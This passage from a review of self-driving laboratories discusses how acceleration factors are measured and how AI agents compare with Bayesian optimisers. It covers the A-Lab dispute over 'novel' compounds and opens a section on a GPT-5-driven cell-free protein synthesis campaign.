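where *F*(*y*) is the share of all possible recipes that score *y* or less. The chance that *n* random recipes all score *y* or less is *F*(*y*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When this equals ½, the campaign has a 50% chance of having found something better than *y*.

For a recipe in the top 1%, *F*(*y*) is 0.99, and *n* = ln ½ / ln 0.99, or about 69 random experiments. A method with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12. Finding a recipe in the top 10% takes seven random experiments, and finding one in the top 0.1% takes 693.

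The number of variables affects how rare good recipes are, though it does not appear in the formula. Suppose a recipe works only if every variable falls within the right tenth of its range. With two variables, 1% of recipes work, and random sampling needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one. With four, 0.01% work, and it needs about 6,900. An optimiser can use each result to narrow the search, so the number of experiments it needs grows more slowly as variables are added. This is probably why published acceleration factors tend to rise with the number of variables, which Adesiji and colleagues call a "blessing of dimensionality".

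Luck also has a large effect on the measured factor. About one random campaign in ten finds a top-1% recipe within 11 experiments, and about one in ten still has none after 228. If an optimiser always needed 12 experiments, comparing it with a single random campaign would give a factor below 1 about a tenth of the time and 19 or more about as often. A simulation can average over a thousand random campaigns, but few laboratories have the resources to run even a second one.

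### What the published factors measure

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, of which about 40% compared the laboratory's method with a reference. Their review covers 42 studies and 63 comparisons. The acceleration factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The review lists 33 of them individually, and they come from three kinds of evidence:

| Where the results came from | Number of factors | Range | Median |
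|---|---|---|---|
| New physical experiments in both campaigns | 7 | 2.5 to 56 | 18 |
| Replays of stored data | 19 | 1.3 to 100 | 5 |
| Computer models | 7 | 1.3 to 25 | 7.4 |

In a replay, the software picks from a table of completed experiments and receives the stored result. This costs almost nothing, and researchers already know which experiment in the table gave the best result. But the software can't pick an experiment that nobody has done, and researchers can keep adjusting the software until it does well on that particular table.

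The highest factor, 100, comes from Ada's search for palladium films that conduct well and can be made without high temperatures. MacLeod and colleagues fitted a model to their experimental data and used it to simulate both the optimiser and random sampling. The optimiser's first 100 simulated experiments did as well as 10,000 random ones. The factor therefore depends on how well the model describes films that Ada never tested.

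The table does not establish that physical experiments save more than replays, although their factors look larger. Two of the seven physical factors, 18 and 56, come from the same study of a robot that searched for tough structures, each for a different target. The reference was a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times, for a total of 1,800 tests, so a factor of 18 seems to mean that the robot needed about 100. If the grid had tested each design only once, the factor would have been 6. Another of the seven compares two versions of Bayesian optimisation, one of which had information from computer simulations, so it shows the value of that information and not of the optimiser.

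Most of the baselines are also easy to beat. In 25 of the 33 cases, the reference was a method that spreads experiments over the whole range without learning from the results, such as random sampling or a grid. Six cases compare one algorithm with another, and only two use a person as the reference. The review's conclusion describes the laboratories as six times faster than random sampling, but the median of the 19 factors measured against random sampling is 5.

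The enhancement factors follow a more regular pattern. They tend to peak after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 experiments for a problem with four variables. After that, random sampling starts to catch up, and once a laboratory has tested most of the range, the order hardly matters. The height of the peak varies from 1.1 to 23 because it depends on the material. A random campaign starts, on average, with a typical recipe, so no method can have an enhancement factor above

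best possible result / median result

If the best recipe is only 20% better than the median one, even a perfect optimiser can't get past 1.2.

Adesiji and colleagues also simulated campaigns with random measurement error. The error changed the height of the peak only slightly, but it sharply increased the number of experiments needed to reach the peak when good recipes occupied a very small region. A factor measured with a precise instrument may therefore not apply to a noisier one.

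### Comparisons with people

Chemists don't usually pick recipes at random. A laboratory that is considering a robot would want to know

factor against the chemist = factor against random sampling / chemist's own factor against random sampling

An optimiser that needs a sixth as many experiments as random sampling is only twice as efficient as a chemist who needs a third as many.

Two of the factors in the review use a person as the reference, and both are 1.3. One compares a person with random search, so it doesn't test an optimiser. In the other, experts and an optimiser looked for the best temperature for making a material, using a computer model with that one variable. The experts took 13 or 14 tries and the optimiser took ten, provided that the researchers had chosen suitable settings for it. One would expect a small gain here, because a person can easily plot the results against temperature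 and see where the peak must be, which nobody can do with six variables.

*Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) describes a harder test. In an online game, 50 expert chemists and engineers tried to find the conditions that give the highest yield in a palladium-catalysed reaction. After each choice, they saw the result of a real experiment. An optimiser also played the game 50 times for comparison.

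After five experiments, the experts' yields were 15% higher on average than the optimiser's. By the fifteenth, the optimiser had overtaken them. It was also more consistent, and went on to reach yields above 99% every time. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions of all, which none of the experts did. The experts presumably started ahead because they knew which conditions usually suit such reactions, while the optimiser had to learn this from the results. For a chemist with enough material for only five experiments, the game's results count against using the optimiser. Combining a chemist's knowledge with the optimiser seems an obvious improvement, and the hybrid that Thomas and colleagues used for yoghurt did roughly that, with a language model in the chemist's place.

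In *Efficient discovery of new medicine formulations using a semi-self-driven robotic formulator*, Ros, Abdalla and colleagues (2025) at University College London looked for liquids that dissolve curcumin, a yellow compound that hardly dissolves in water. They allowed five additives at six concentrations each, giving 7,776 (6<sup>5</sup>) possible combinations. The robot prepared 96 combinations spread over the whole range, then five batches of 32 that a Bayesian optimiser chose. People loaded the powder and carried plates between machines.

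After 256 combinations, the team had seven that dissolved more than 10 milligrams per millilitre. When they made the seven again by hand, three stayed at about that level. Ros and colleagues report that in six days their system tests seven times as many formulations as a "representative skilled formulator" would, with a quarter of the human working time. If their estimate of the formulator's pace is fair, that is a large gain in throughput, 28 times as many formulations per hour of human work. All four researchers are founders of a company, Implexis. No formulator tried to solve the same problem, so the study can't show whether a person would have needed more or fewer than 256 attempts.

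Ros and colleagues tested the optimiser's choices in a replay of the 256 results. The optimiser needed about 50 samples on average to find the best one, while a random order would need 128.5, or about 2.6 times as many. Adesiji and colleagues list the study with a factor of 5, perhaps because they divided 256 by 50, which would assume that random sampling always finds the best recipe last. Ros and colleagues say the robot's imprecise pipetting, among other sources of error, made the optimiser less efficient than it could be.

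### Language-model agents against optimisers

Researchers now also test whether language-model agents can choose experiments better than a Bayesian optimiser. This is a harder baseline to beat than random sampling, so halving the number of experiments relative to it would be a much stronger result.

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, ran one with real liquids. Their robot mixes red, yellow and blue food colouring with water and measures how much light the mixture absorbs at three wavelengths. The goal is to match a target mixture to within the instrument's error. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 and a Bayesian optimiser each had 48 attempts at three targets:

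| Target | Attempts by the optimiser | Attempts by the agent | Agent's acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 1.5 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 | At least 4.4 |

The agent could not rely on knowledge of colours, because its instructions called the liquids and measurements only *x* and *y*. It began with equal parts of all four liquids and then tried each liquid alone, whereas the optimiser began with 12 random mixtures. This accounts for seven of the 11 attempts that the agent saved on each of the first two targets, so a shorter opening for the optimiser might have closed much of the gap. Each method also had only one campaign per target. On target 2, the optimiser took longer to get within the error band but ended with about half the agent's error.

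Like the agents that Thomas and colleagues tested, this one had software for Bayesian optimisation but never used it. It fitted simple curves instead, including some that level off as the amount of dye increases. That may have been a good decision, because a curve of roughly the right shape needs fewer data points than a Gaussian process. The approach would be less useful for a material whose behaviour no simple curve describes.

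In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an agent also based on Claude Opus 5 chose which of 28 samples to run through an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. The samples came from a reaction that makes a dye, with six oxidants at four doses each and four controls. The main purpose was to show that an agent can operate a real instrument within limits that people set. In the physical experiment, the researcher asked for all 28 samples, so the agent could not show that it could find the best one early. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the stored results with various limits on the number of measurements.

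The agent typically reached the best sample at about its seventh measurement, against an average of 14.5 in random order. It found the best sample in two of three campaigns limited to four measurements, and in every campaign with a limit of eight or more. At 15 minutes per measurement, it saved nearly two hours of instrument time, minus the 10 to 24 minutes its reasoning took per campaign. But when the limit was 28, enough to measure every sample, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one only at the 21st measurement. Users who want a quick answer apparently have to tell the agent so or set a low limit.

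Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with a Bayesian optimiser or a fixed plan, and they say that comparing an informed strategy with random order is not fair. A chemist could measure one dose of each oxidant and then the other three doses of the best one. That would take at most nine measurements, hardly more than the agent's seven, as long as the best oxidant already stood out at the dose tested.

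The largest claimed saving over Bayesian optimisation is in formulating drugs that dissolve poorly. In *Agentic Systems for Sample-Efficient Drug Formulation Design*, Craig, Bannigan and colleagues report that their agent matched Bayesian optimisation with a quarter of the experiments. The agent could draw on structured experimental data, and its formulations dissolved 45% more drug on average with that data than without it. If the data has to be collected first, those experiments count towards the total, but a company that already has the data doesn't need to run them. The agent's second batch was 33% better than its first, so it either learned from its own results or benefited from a second try.

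*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with less favourable results. It compared five leading language models with statistical optimisers on seven sets of stored results, including proteins, chemical reactions and catalysts. The models beat the best statistical method on two of the sets and did worse on others. Averaged over all seven, no version of the models clearly beat the average statistical method, with or without extra reasoning or a statistical tool.

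Akke and colleagues also looked at why, and found that knowing the chemistry saved about one batch of experiments on average, but the effect varied so much that it could have been zero. The knowledge sometimes did harm, as when two models kept avoiding the ligand that gave the best result in one reaction. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, yet they mostly picked recipes close to ones they had already tried. They also responded too strongly to new results. Gupta and colleagues had found almost the opposite a year earlier, when shuffling the results made no difference to the models' performance. The studies used different models and tasks, so both may be right.

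The evidence so far suggests that agents can beat optimisers on particular problems, but not that a laboratory should expect the same result on a new problem. It may be better to combine them. In *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent sets up a Bayesian optimisation campaign and repairs it when something goes wrong, while the optimiser still does the calculations. The paper cites a study in which such a combination beat both an agent alone and an optimiser alone, though only on artificial test functions.

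### When the experiments run on a computer

In AI research, by contrast, experiments consist of running programs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 language models on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent always did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

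The baseline was much tougher than random sampling. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each problem without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and kept the best attempt. Their measure is essentially an acceleration factor with processor hours in place of experiments:

compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needs / processor hours the model needs

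The multiplier compares the number of experiments an expert and a model need to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final solutions relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 14.6 months. Much of the recent progress has therefore been in reaching a given score sooner.

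A multiplier of 2.3 against the best of several experts is impressive, and many laboratories could not show as much for their robots against a single expert. But it might not be as high in a wet lab, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems whose solutions a program can score precisely, usually in under ten minutes. When they withheld the scores on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores.

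The best experts also handled random variation better. They first measured how much results differed between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. Skipping repeats does little harm when results vary little, but with living cells it could misdirect several rounds of work.

### What a factor of 6 means for the calendar

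On TasteVal, halving the processor hours also halves the elapsed computing time, because each attempt runs its experiments one after another on one processor. In a physical laboratory, the time saved by running fewer experiments depends on how many can run at once.

Take the search for a top-1% recipe, with 69 random experiments or 12 chosen ones. If the optimiser waits for each result before choosing again, the times at three of the laboratories described so far would be roughly:

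| Laboratory | 69 random experiments | 12 chosen experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-mixing robot, 5 minutes each | 5 h 45 min | 1 h |
| Ada, 20 minutes each | 23 h | 4 h |
| Formulation robot, up to 96 overnight | 1 day | 12 days |

The colour-mixing robot and Ada handle one sample at a time, so they finish almost six times as fast when an optimiser cuts the number of samples from 69 to 12. The formulation robot shakes its 96-well plates overnight. It can test all 69 random samples on one plate in a single night, because none of them depends on another's result. An optimiser that chose one sample per night would take 12 nights. Choosing four per night would cut this to three, if 12 samples were still enough, but that is slower than random sampling. In practice, Ros and colleagues chose 32 at a time.

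Using fewer samples can still be worth it when the material is scarce or each test is expensive. The saving is smaller when a plate costs the same to run full or nearly empty. The optimiser helps most when good recipes are so rare that random sampling would fill many plates. Finding a recipe in the top 0.01% would take about 6,900 random samples, or 73 nights at one plate per night. An optimiser that needed a sixth as many samples and used full plates would take 12 nights.

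In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (2024), Volk and Abolhasani recommend that laboratories report throughput, precision and how long they can run without help, as well as how efficiently they optimise. Readers can use those figures in the time model from the previous section to estimate how long a campaign would take. Ada's saving of 19 hours would disappear if the robot took an extra day to prepare. Reducing the number of experiments by a factor of 6 makes a campaign six times shorter only if the laboratory would otherwise have used the reference method, runs its experiments one at a time, and spends hardly any time on anything else.

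## Autonomous campaigns in chemistry and materials science

Most claims about self-driving laboratories rest on a single campaign. A team builds a laboratory, runs it for some days or weeks and publishes the results. Such a report can show that the system worked once, on problems the team had chosen. It usually can't show how long the work would have taken without the system, because nobody ran the same search by hand at the same time. If the report gives a speed-up, the time for the manual work is probably an estimate.

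A campaign can also run smoothly and still reach the wrong conclusions. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, argue that laboratories should count valid experiments and confirmed claims separately, because a laboratory can raise its output without adding evidence for any claim. A-Lab, probably the best-known self-driving laboratory in materials science, had this problem.

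### How A-Lab makes and checks a powder

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes powders, mostly oxides and phosphates, by mixing and heating simpler powders called precursors. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described its first big campaign in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, which they later corrected and retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

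The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of compounds with calculated energies. The calculations use density functional theory, a standard approximation to quantum mechanics, and compare each compound with its competitors:

decomposition energy = energy of the compound − lowest energy of any mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition

A negative value means that the compound should not decompose at absolute zero. The team started with compounds listed in the database as theoretical that were stable or less than 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom from stability. It excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, along with any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes from over 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 should be stable in air. The team chose 58 of these with easily obtained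 precursors.

For each target material, a model trained on published recipes finds similar materials and reuses their precursors, much as a chemist would. It proposes up to five sets of precursors. A second model suggests a temperature for each set, and A-Lab uses the average so that all the mixtures can share a furnace.

A robot weighs the powders into a vial, adds ethanol and ten small zirconia balls, and spins the vial for nine minutes. It transfers the slurry to a crucible and dries it. A second robot arm loads up to eight crucibles into one of four furnaces. The furnace warms by 2 °C a minute up to 300 °C and by 15 °C a minute after that, then holds its top temperature for four hours. For a run at 1,000 °C, heating and holding take about seven hours before cooling starts. A shaker grinds the product, a third arm carries it to an X-ray instrument, and an eight-minute scan records its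 diffraction pattern. Software uses the pattern to estimate how much of the powder is the target material.

If the target makes up half or less of the product, A-Lab revises the recipe. Unlike a Bayesian optimiser, its algorithm has some chemistry built in. It assumes that solids react two at a time. To see which intermediate compounds form, it repeats the failed recipe at 300 °C below the original temperature, then in steps of 100 °C. Some intermediates are dead ends, because turning them into the target releases hardly any energy. One recipe for the phosphate CaFe<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>O<sub>9</sub> got stuck at two intermediates with only 8 meV per atom left to release. A-Lab switched to precursors that form a different intermediate, with 77 meV per atom left, and the yield rose by about 70%. The algorithm also records every reaction it observes between two solids, 88 in this campaign,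 and skips recipes that lead to a known dead end. This can reduce the number of recipes to test by up to 80%.

### The claim of 41 new compounds

In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab had made 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets in 17 days, after testing 355 recipes. Thirty-five of the 41 came from recipes borrowed from the literature, so the closed loop contributed relatively little. Its revised recipes improved the yield of nine targets, six of which had produced nothing before.

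Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised objections on the social network X, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University offered to work with him on a full analysis. In the resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the 41 products, plus two that people had obtained by regrinding and reheating failed samples, and concluded that none of the 43 was new.

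A-Lab's makers had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the powder. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of these:

| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The assumed structure fits the X-ray pattern very badly | 18 |
| The team had replaced the predicted structure with a different one to get a fit | 8 |
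| Nothing shows that the metal atoms are arranged as predicted, and a version with mixed-up atoms is already known | 24 |
| The compound is right, but others had already reported it | 3 |

They accept that A-Lab correctly made three of its targets, although two of the X-ray fits were poor. Other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told Chemistry World (2024) that the approach was very interesting and "worthy of high-level publication". She thinks it suits molecules better than inorganic solids. A molecule with a different composition packs into an obviously different crystal, while a solid such as an oxide can swap some of its metal atoms for others and keep the same structure. A-Lab's software misidentified several such variants as new compounds.

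### Why diffraction patterns mislead software

Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, given by Bragg's law:

λ = 2*d* sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, *d* the distance between repeating layers and θ the angle between the beam and the layers. A powder therefore produces a row of peaks. Their positions depend on the distances between layers, and their heights depend on the types and positions of the atoms. To identify a powder, chemists assume a list of compounds, calculate the pattern those compounds would produce and adjust the details until it matches the measurement, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. A good match shows that the assumed compounds could have produced the pattern, but other compounds might have produced it too.

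Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub> is one of the two products that needed human help. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel have fixed places, but in a mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years, the two metals occupy the same places at random. Neighbouring layers differ only in the predicted crystal, so its structure repeats every 0.420 nanometres instead of every 0.210. With A-Lab's X-rays (λ = 0.154 nm), this longer repeat should give an extra peak at 2θ = 21.1°, but A-Lab's pattern has no such peak.

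The other peaks do reveal the composition. The repeating unit of the crystal is 0.4214 nm wide in pure magnesium oxide, 0.4172 nm in pure nickel oxide and 0.4203 nm in A-Lab's sample. The sample's value is about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected if a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel. The recipe had combined the right metals in the right proportion, but had made the familiar disordered material.

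Often there is no clear missing peak to look for. Five of the products were lead-antimony oxides in which another metal replaces some of the antimony. In one, that metal is tin. X-rays scatter off electrons, and tin has 50 while antimony has 51, so swapping the two barely changes the pattern. Chemists described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. For another product, an oxide of magnesium, copper and vanadium, the peak to look for would appear at 9.3°, but A-Lab's scans start at 10°.

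Software that rates a match with a single score has trouble with such cases. A missing small peak and a slightly wrong peak shape may worsen the score by the same amount, but the missing peak can rule out the claimed structure, while the wrong shape usually means little. An expert knows which peak the question depends on and also checks whether known materials might explain the pattern.

The predictions themselves make the problem worse. The Materials Project lists only ordered crystals because its calculations can't handle a position that is three quarters magnesium and one quarter nickel. Its energies also apply at absolute zero, whereas heat favours disorder. If two metals share a position equally, the disorder lowers the free energy, which decides what is stable at a given temperature, by

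*kT* ln 2

per shared position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV. If keeping the metals apart saves less energy than that, they will tend to mix in the furnace, however stable the ordered crystal looks in the database.

### What the correction changed

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied to Palgrave in December 2023 that a human could certainly do a better refinement, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. His reply is a fair defence of the experiment, but it does not justify the word "novel" in the paper's title.

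In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the patterns of the other 40 reported successes by hand. The reanalysis, which outside reviewers checked, confirmed 36 and left four undecided.

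| | 2023 paper | Corrected paper | Leeman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 | 58 |
| Targets made | 41 | 36, with 4 more undecided | 3 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% | 5% |
| New to science | 41 | No claim | None |

In the 2023 version, the team wrote that it knew of no earlier reports of anyone making the material for 52 of the 58 targets. In the corrected version, the team acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of them.

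Part of the gap between 36 and 3 comes from different definitions. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a different material, usually a known one. The two sides also interpret some diffraction patterns differently. The new analysis still relies on X-ray diffraction alone, and it does not show that the samples are pure, since many contain prominent by-products.

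The critics were right about novelty, but the engineering is still considerable. In 17 days, a robot that had not been given the recipes turned 36 formulas into powders that contain the intended compound or a disordered form of it. This is a rate of synthesis, and a rate of discovery can't be inferred from it.

### The same kind of predictions, tested by hand

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how chemists without robots fare with such predictions, though for metallic compounds instead of oxides. The team, at the University of Florida, picked 34 compounds that databases list as stable or nearly stable and melted the ingredients together with an electric arc. They counted a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

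Three of the 34 clearly met this standard. A fourth sample formed a new structure, though not the predicted one, at a composition that appears in a 1974 paper. Ten were disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and eleven were mixtures of other compounds. Three more were already known, which the team discovered only in a later, more thorough literature search, so people can make the same mistake as A-Lab even when they know about it.

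Success rates elsewhere vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all previously unreported and with the predicted structure, and another that made none of 15. The successful group stayed within one well-understood chemical family and did its own calculations for the competing compounds. Choosing better targets can apparently raise the success rate far more than using a robot can.

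A filter that needs no furnace time might already help. A published model estimates from a compound's formula alone how likely the compound is to be disordered. It gave the three clear successes a probability of 20% or less, and nearly all of the ten disordered compounds more than 50%.

### A-Lab's map of 1,035 reactions

*The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports A-Lab's most convincing later work, which did not involve claims of new materials. A-Lab mixed 46 common precursors in every possible pair, for a total of 1,035 combinations, and heated each for an hour. Chemists mostly publish recipes that worked, so a systematic record of failures is valuable in itself.

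By the definitions used here, this was more automation than autonomy, because people had fixed the list of pairs in advance. Human experts also made the final judgment on the results, checking all 1,950 refinements that the software produced. That was sensible after the dispute over the first campaign, but at five minutes per refinement, it would take more than 160 hours of expert work.

The heating temperatures followed Tammann's rule, an old rule of thumb that two solids begin to react at two thirds of the lower of their melting points. Chemists use it widely, but nobody had tested it systematically. Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* that only 25% of the 1,000 samples they could analyse contained a product of both precursors. Another 37% were unchanged, and in 38% a precursor had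 changed on its own, for instance by decomposing. The test slightly disadvantaged the rule, because A-Lab rounded the temperatures down to the nearest 100 °C and allowed only an hour for each reaction.

Each of these experiments reveals only whether the reaction starts above or below one temperature. That is enough to fit a model if there are many of them. The model assumes that

probability of a reaction at temperature *T* = Φ((ln *T* − μ) / σ)

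where Φ is the S-shaped curve that belongs to the bell curve, σ is the spread, and μ depends on three properties of the pair: the lower of the two melting or decomposition temperatures, the ratio between them, and the calculated reaction energy. The team trained it on A-Lab's results and 866 experiments from the literature. They then tested it on 26 reactions for which direct measurements of the starting temperature exist. Tammann's rule was wrong by 131 °C on average and the model by 88 °C. Adding 29 more properties, which a language model had helped to devise, brought no improvement.

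This comparison uses a measured baseline, which is rare in this field. The gain is modest for a laboratory that searches in steps of 100 °C, and the model explains only about 30% of the variation between the 26 reactions. Still, the result is new knowledge that other chemists can use without a robot, and gathering it by hand would have been tedious.

### A hundred times human speed

In June 2026, the *Scientific American* article *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reported that A-Lab "iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher", but gave no measurement to support this. The figure likely comes from an older Berkeley Lab announcement, which says that A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as a person and gives its output as 100 to 200 samples a day.

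These numbers imply that a person manages about two samples a day. In its 17-day campaign, A-Lab tested 353 recipes by the corrected count, or 21 a day, which is about ten times the implied human rate. Even that ratio overstates A-Lab's advantage if the person has a furnace that holds eight crucibles, since loading eight doesn't take four times as long as loading two.

The word "iterates" is a bigger problem, because it suggests that each round takes a hundredth of the time. If a chemist needed two weeks per round, including the thinking, a round that was a hundred times faster would take about three hours and twenty minutes. In the first campaign, the furnace held its top temperature for longer than that. With the heating schedule used for the 1,035 reactions, a sample heated to 1,000 °C still spends nearly six hours in the furnace before it begins to cool. A-Lab can be much quicker than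 a person at every step except the heating, and it works at night, although a graduate student has to fix some faults remotely. But the hundredfold figure can only describe samples per day, and no published comparison supports even that.

Ceder told Berkeley Lab that the important thing is "not working in parallel, but instead to iterate rapidly". By that standard, the main figure to report is how long each round takes.

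### Five weeks instead of an estimated sixty

One of the most striking claims about speed comes from a search for a catalyst to convert carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics, using electricity. *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how robots made metal alloy powders and a test rig tested 30 of them in parallel in two hours. A model was then trained on the results to identify promising alloys.

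The model was of an unusually readable kind. It adds up one curve for each property of the alloy:

score = constant + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + …

Each *x* is a property, such as how strongly an intermediate sticks to the surface, and each curve *f* shows how that property raises or lowers the score. The scientists could redraw any curve that contradicted what they knew about the reaction. They corrected the model this way without having to run more experiments.

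The search found a catalyst with record performance for propylene in five weeks, against an estimated 60 weeks of conventional work. That estimate depends heavily on what equipment the conventional laboratory is assumed to have. If each test takes two hours, 30 tests take 60 hours one after another but only two hours in the parallel rig, so the rig alone makes testing 30 times as fast, without AI. The factor of 12 combines the effects of the robots, the rig, the model and the scientists' corrections. To separate them, someone would have to run the same robots and rig with a simpler way of choosing alloys. Edward Sargent, who worked on the search, also co-wrote the account, which is based on a conference rather than an independent evaluation.

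The catalyst result is also easier to verify than A-Lab's compounds. The team wanted propylene, and an instrument can measure how much the catalyst produces. For that purpose, it matters little whether the metal atoms are ordered or whether a related alloy appears in a paper from 1985. The search was closer to optimisation than to discovery, because the scientists knew what the catalyst had to do and looked for the alloy that did it best. The measurements must still cover what matters, which for a commercial catalyst includes lifetime and cost.

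### Tuning known materials in a flow of liquid

Rounds of experiments can also be much faster when the aim is to optimise a known material that forms in a liquid, with no need to prove that it is a new substance. Xu and colleagues mention the Artificial Chemist, a North Carolina State University system that used machine learning and flow chemistry to tune perovskite quantum dots. These are crystals a few nanometres wide, and their colour depends on their size and composition.

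In a flow reactor, pumps push the ingredients through a thin tube, and a detector measures the product as it passes. To try another recipe, the software changes the pump speeds. The simplest procedure is to wait until the new mixture has filled the tube and then take one reading. Alternatively, the pumps can change speed gradually while the detector measures continuously. The software then has to match each reading with the pump speeds when that liquid entered the tube.

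If filling the tube takes ten minutes and the detector takes a reading every ten seconds, the gradual method gives 360 readings an hour instead of six. Neighbouring readings come from almost identical recipes, so together they give less than 60 times as much information. A large number of measurements or samples is therefore a poor guide to how much researchers have learned from a campaign. The method also doesn't suit A-Lab, whose powders don't flow and need hours in a furnace.

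### Plans from a general-purpose agent

Language-model agents are now speeding up the work that comes before laboratory experiments. For *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, a commercial coding assistant, access to a database of about 15 million calculations on crystals and a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions between pairs of stable compounds. They then asked it to find a cheap, non-toxic solar-cell material that nobody had yet tried in a cell.

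The agent first considered SrSnS<sub>2</sub> but rejected it because forming it from its two sulfides releases only 6 meV per atom. At furnace temperatures, the tendency toward disorder would outweigh this small energy gain, and the product would probably be a random mixture. Many of A-Lab's targets had the same problem. The agent then chose Sr<sub>2</sub>ZnP<sub>2</sub>, which chemists have made once, in 2011, and wrote a synthesis plan with ingredients, crucible and temperatures. The whole answer took 4 minutes and 20 seconds. With web search alone, the same agent proposed a compound already discussed in the literature and could not check its stability.

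When asked for a material that is stable in air, the agent designed Sr<sub>2</sub>ZrCu<sub>2</sub>S<sub>5</sub>. Its band gap, which determines what light a solar cell can absorb, was uncertain, so the agent requested a more accurate calculation before any experiment. Pires and colleagues did the calculation and found that the gap was too small. A backup material that the agent had found with a structure-generating program did better.

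The agent's reaction table also has limits. When Pires and colleagues ranked possible recipes by the energy they release, the ranking did worse than chance at identifying the ones chemists had used, because the most energetic reactions involve ingredients that nobody handles in open air. In A-Lab's data on pairs of powders, the calculated reaction energy also had little to do with whether the two reacted at the temperature tested. Reaction energy can help to avoid an unproductive route, as it did for A-Lab's phosphate, but it is a poor guide to choosing a recipe from scratch.

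All the results are calculations and plans, each from a single run, and nobody has yet tried any of the agent's synthesis recipes. The agent produced its three answers about solar cells in 26 minutes, but Pires and colleagues point out that checking a synthesis requires a laboratory and often takes weeks.

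## AI-directed experiments in biology

In biology, robots have carried out thousands of recipes from a language model. Many biological experiments suit robots because they use only a few drops of liquid, take about a day, and give a result that an instrument can read from the liquid's brightness.

In one of the largest campaigns, OpenAI connected its language model GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the combined system made a test protein for 40% less than the best published method. The researchers are all current or former employees of the two companies, which also paid for the work.

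### Making protein without living cells

To make a protein, biologists usually put its gene into living cells and grow the cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, they break the cells open and use the liquid inside, called cell extract or lysate, which still contains the machinery that reads DNA and assembles proteins. They add DNA, amino acids, salts and a source of energy, and the mixture makes protein in a test tube. Researchers use the method to test proteins quickly, and one antibody-based drug already depends on it for commercial production.

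The ingredients affect one another, which makes it hard to find a mixture that is both cheap and productive. GPT-5's task was to minimise

cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture / grams of protein per litre

The protein was superfolder green fluorescent protein, a common test case because it glows. The brighter the mixture, the more protein it contains.

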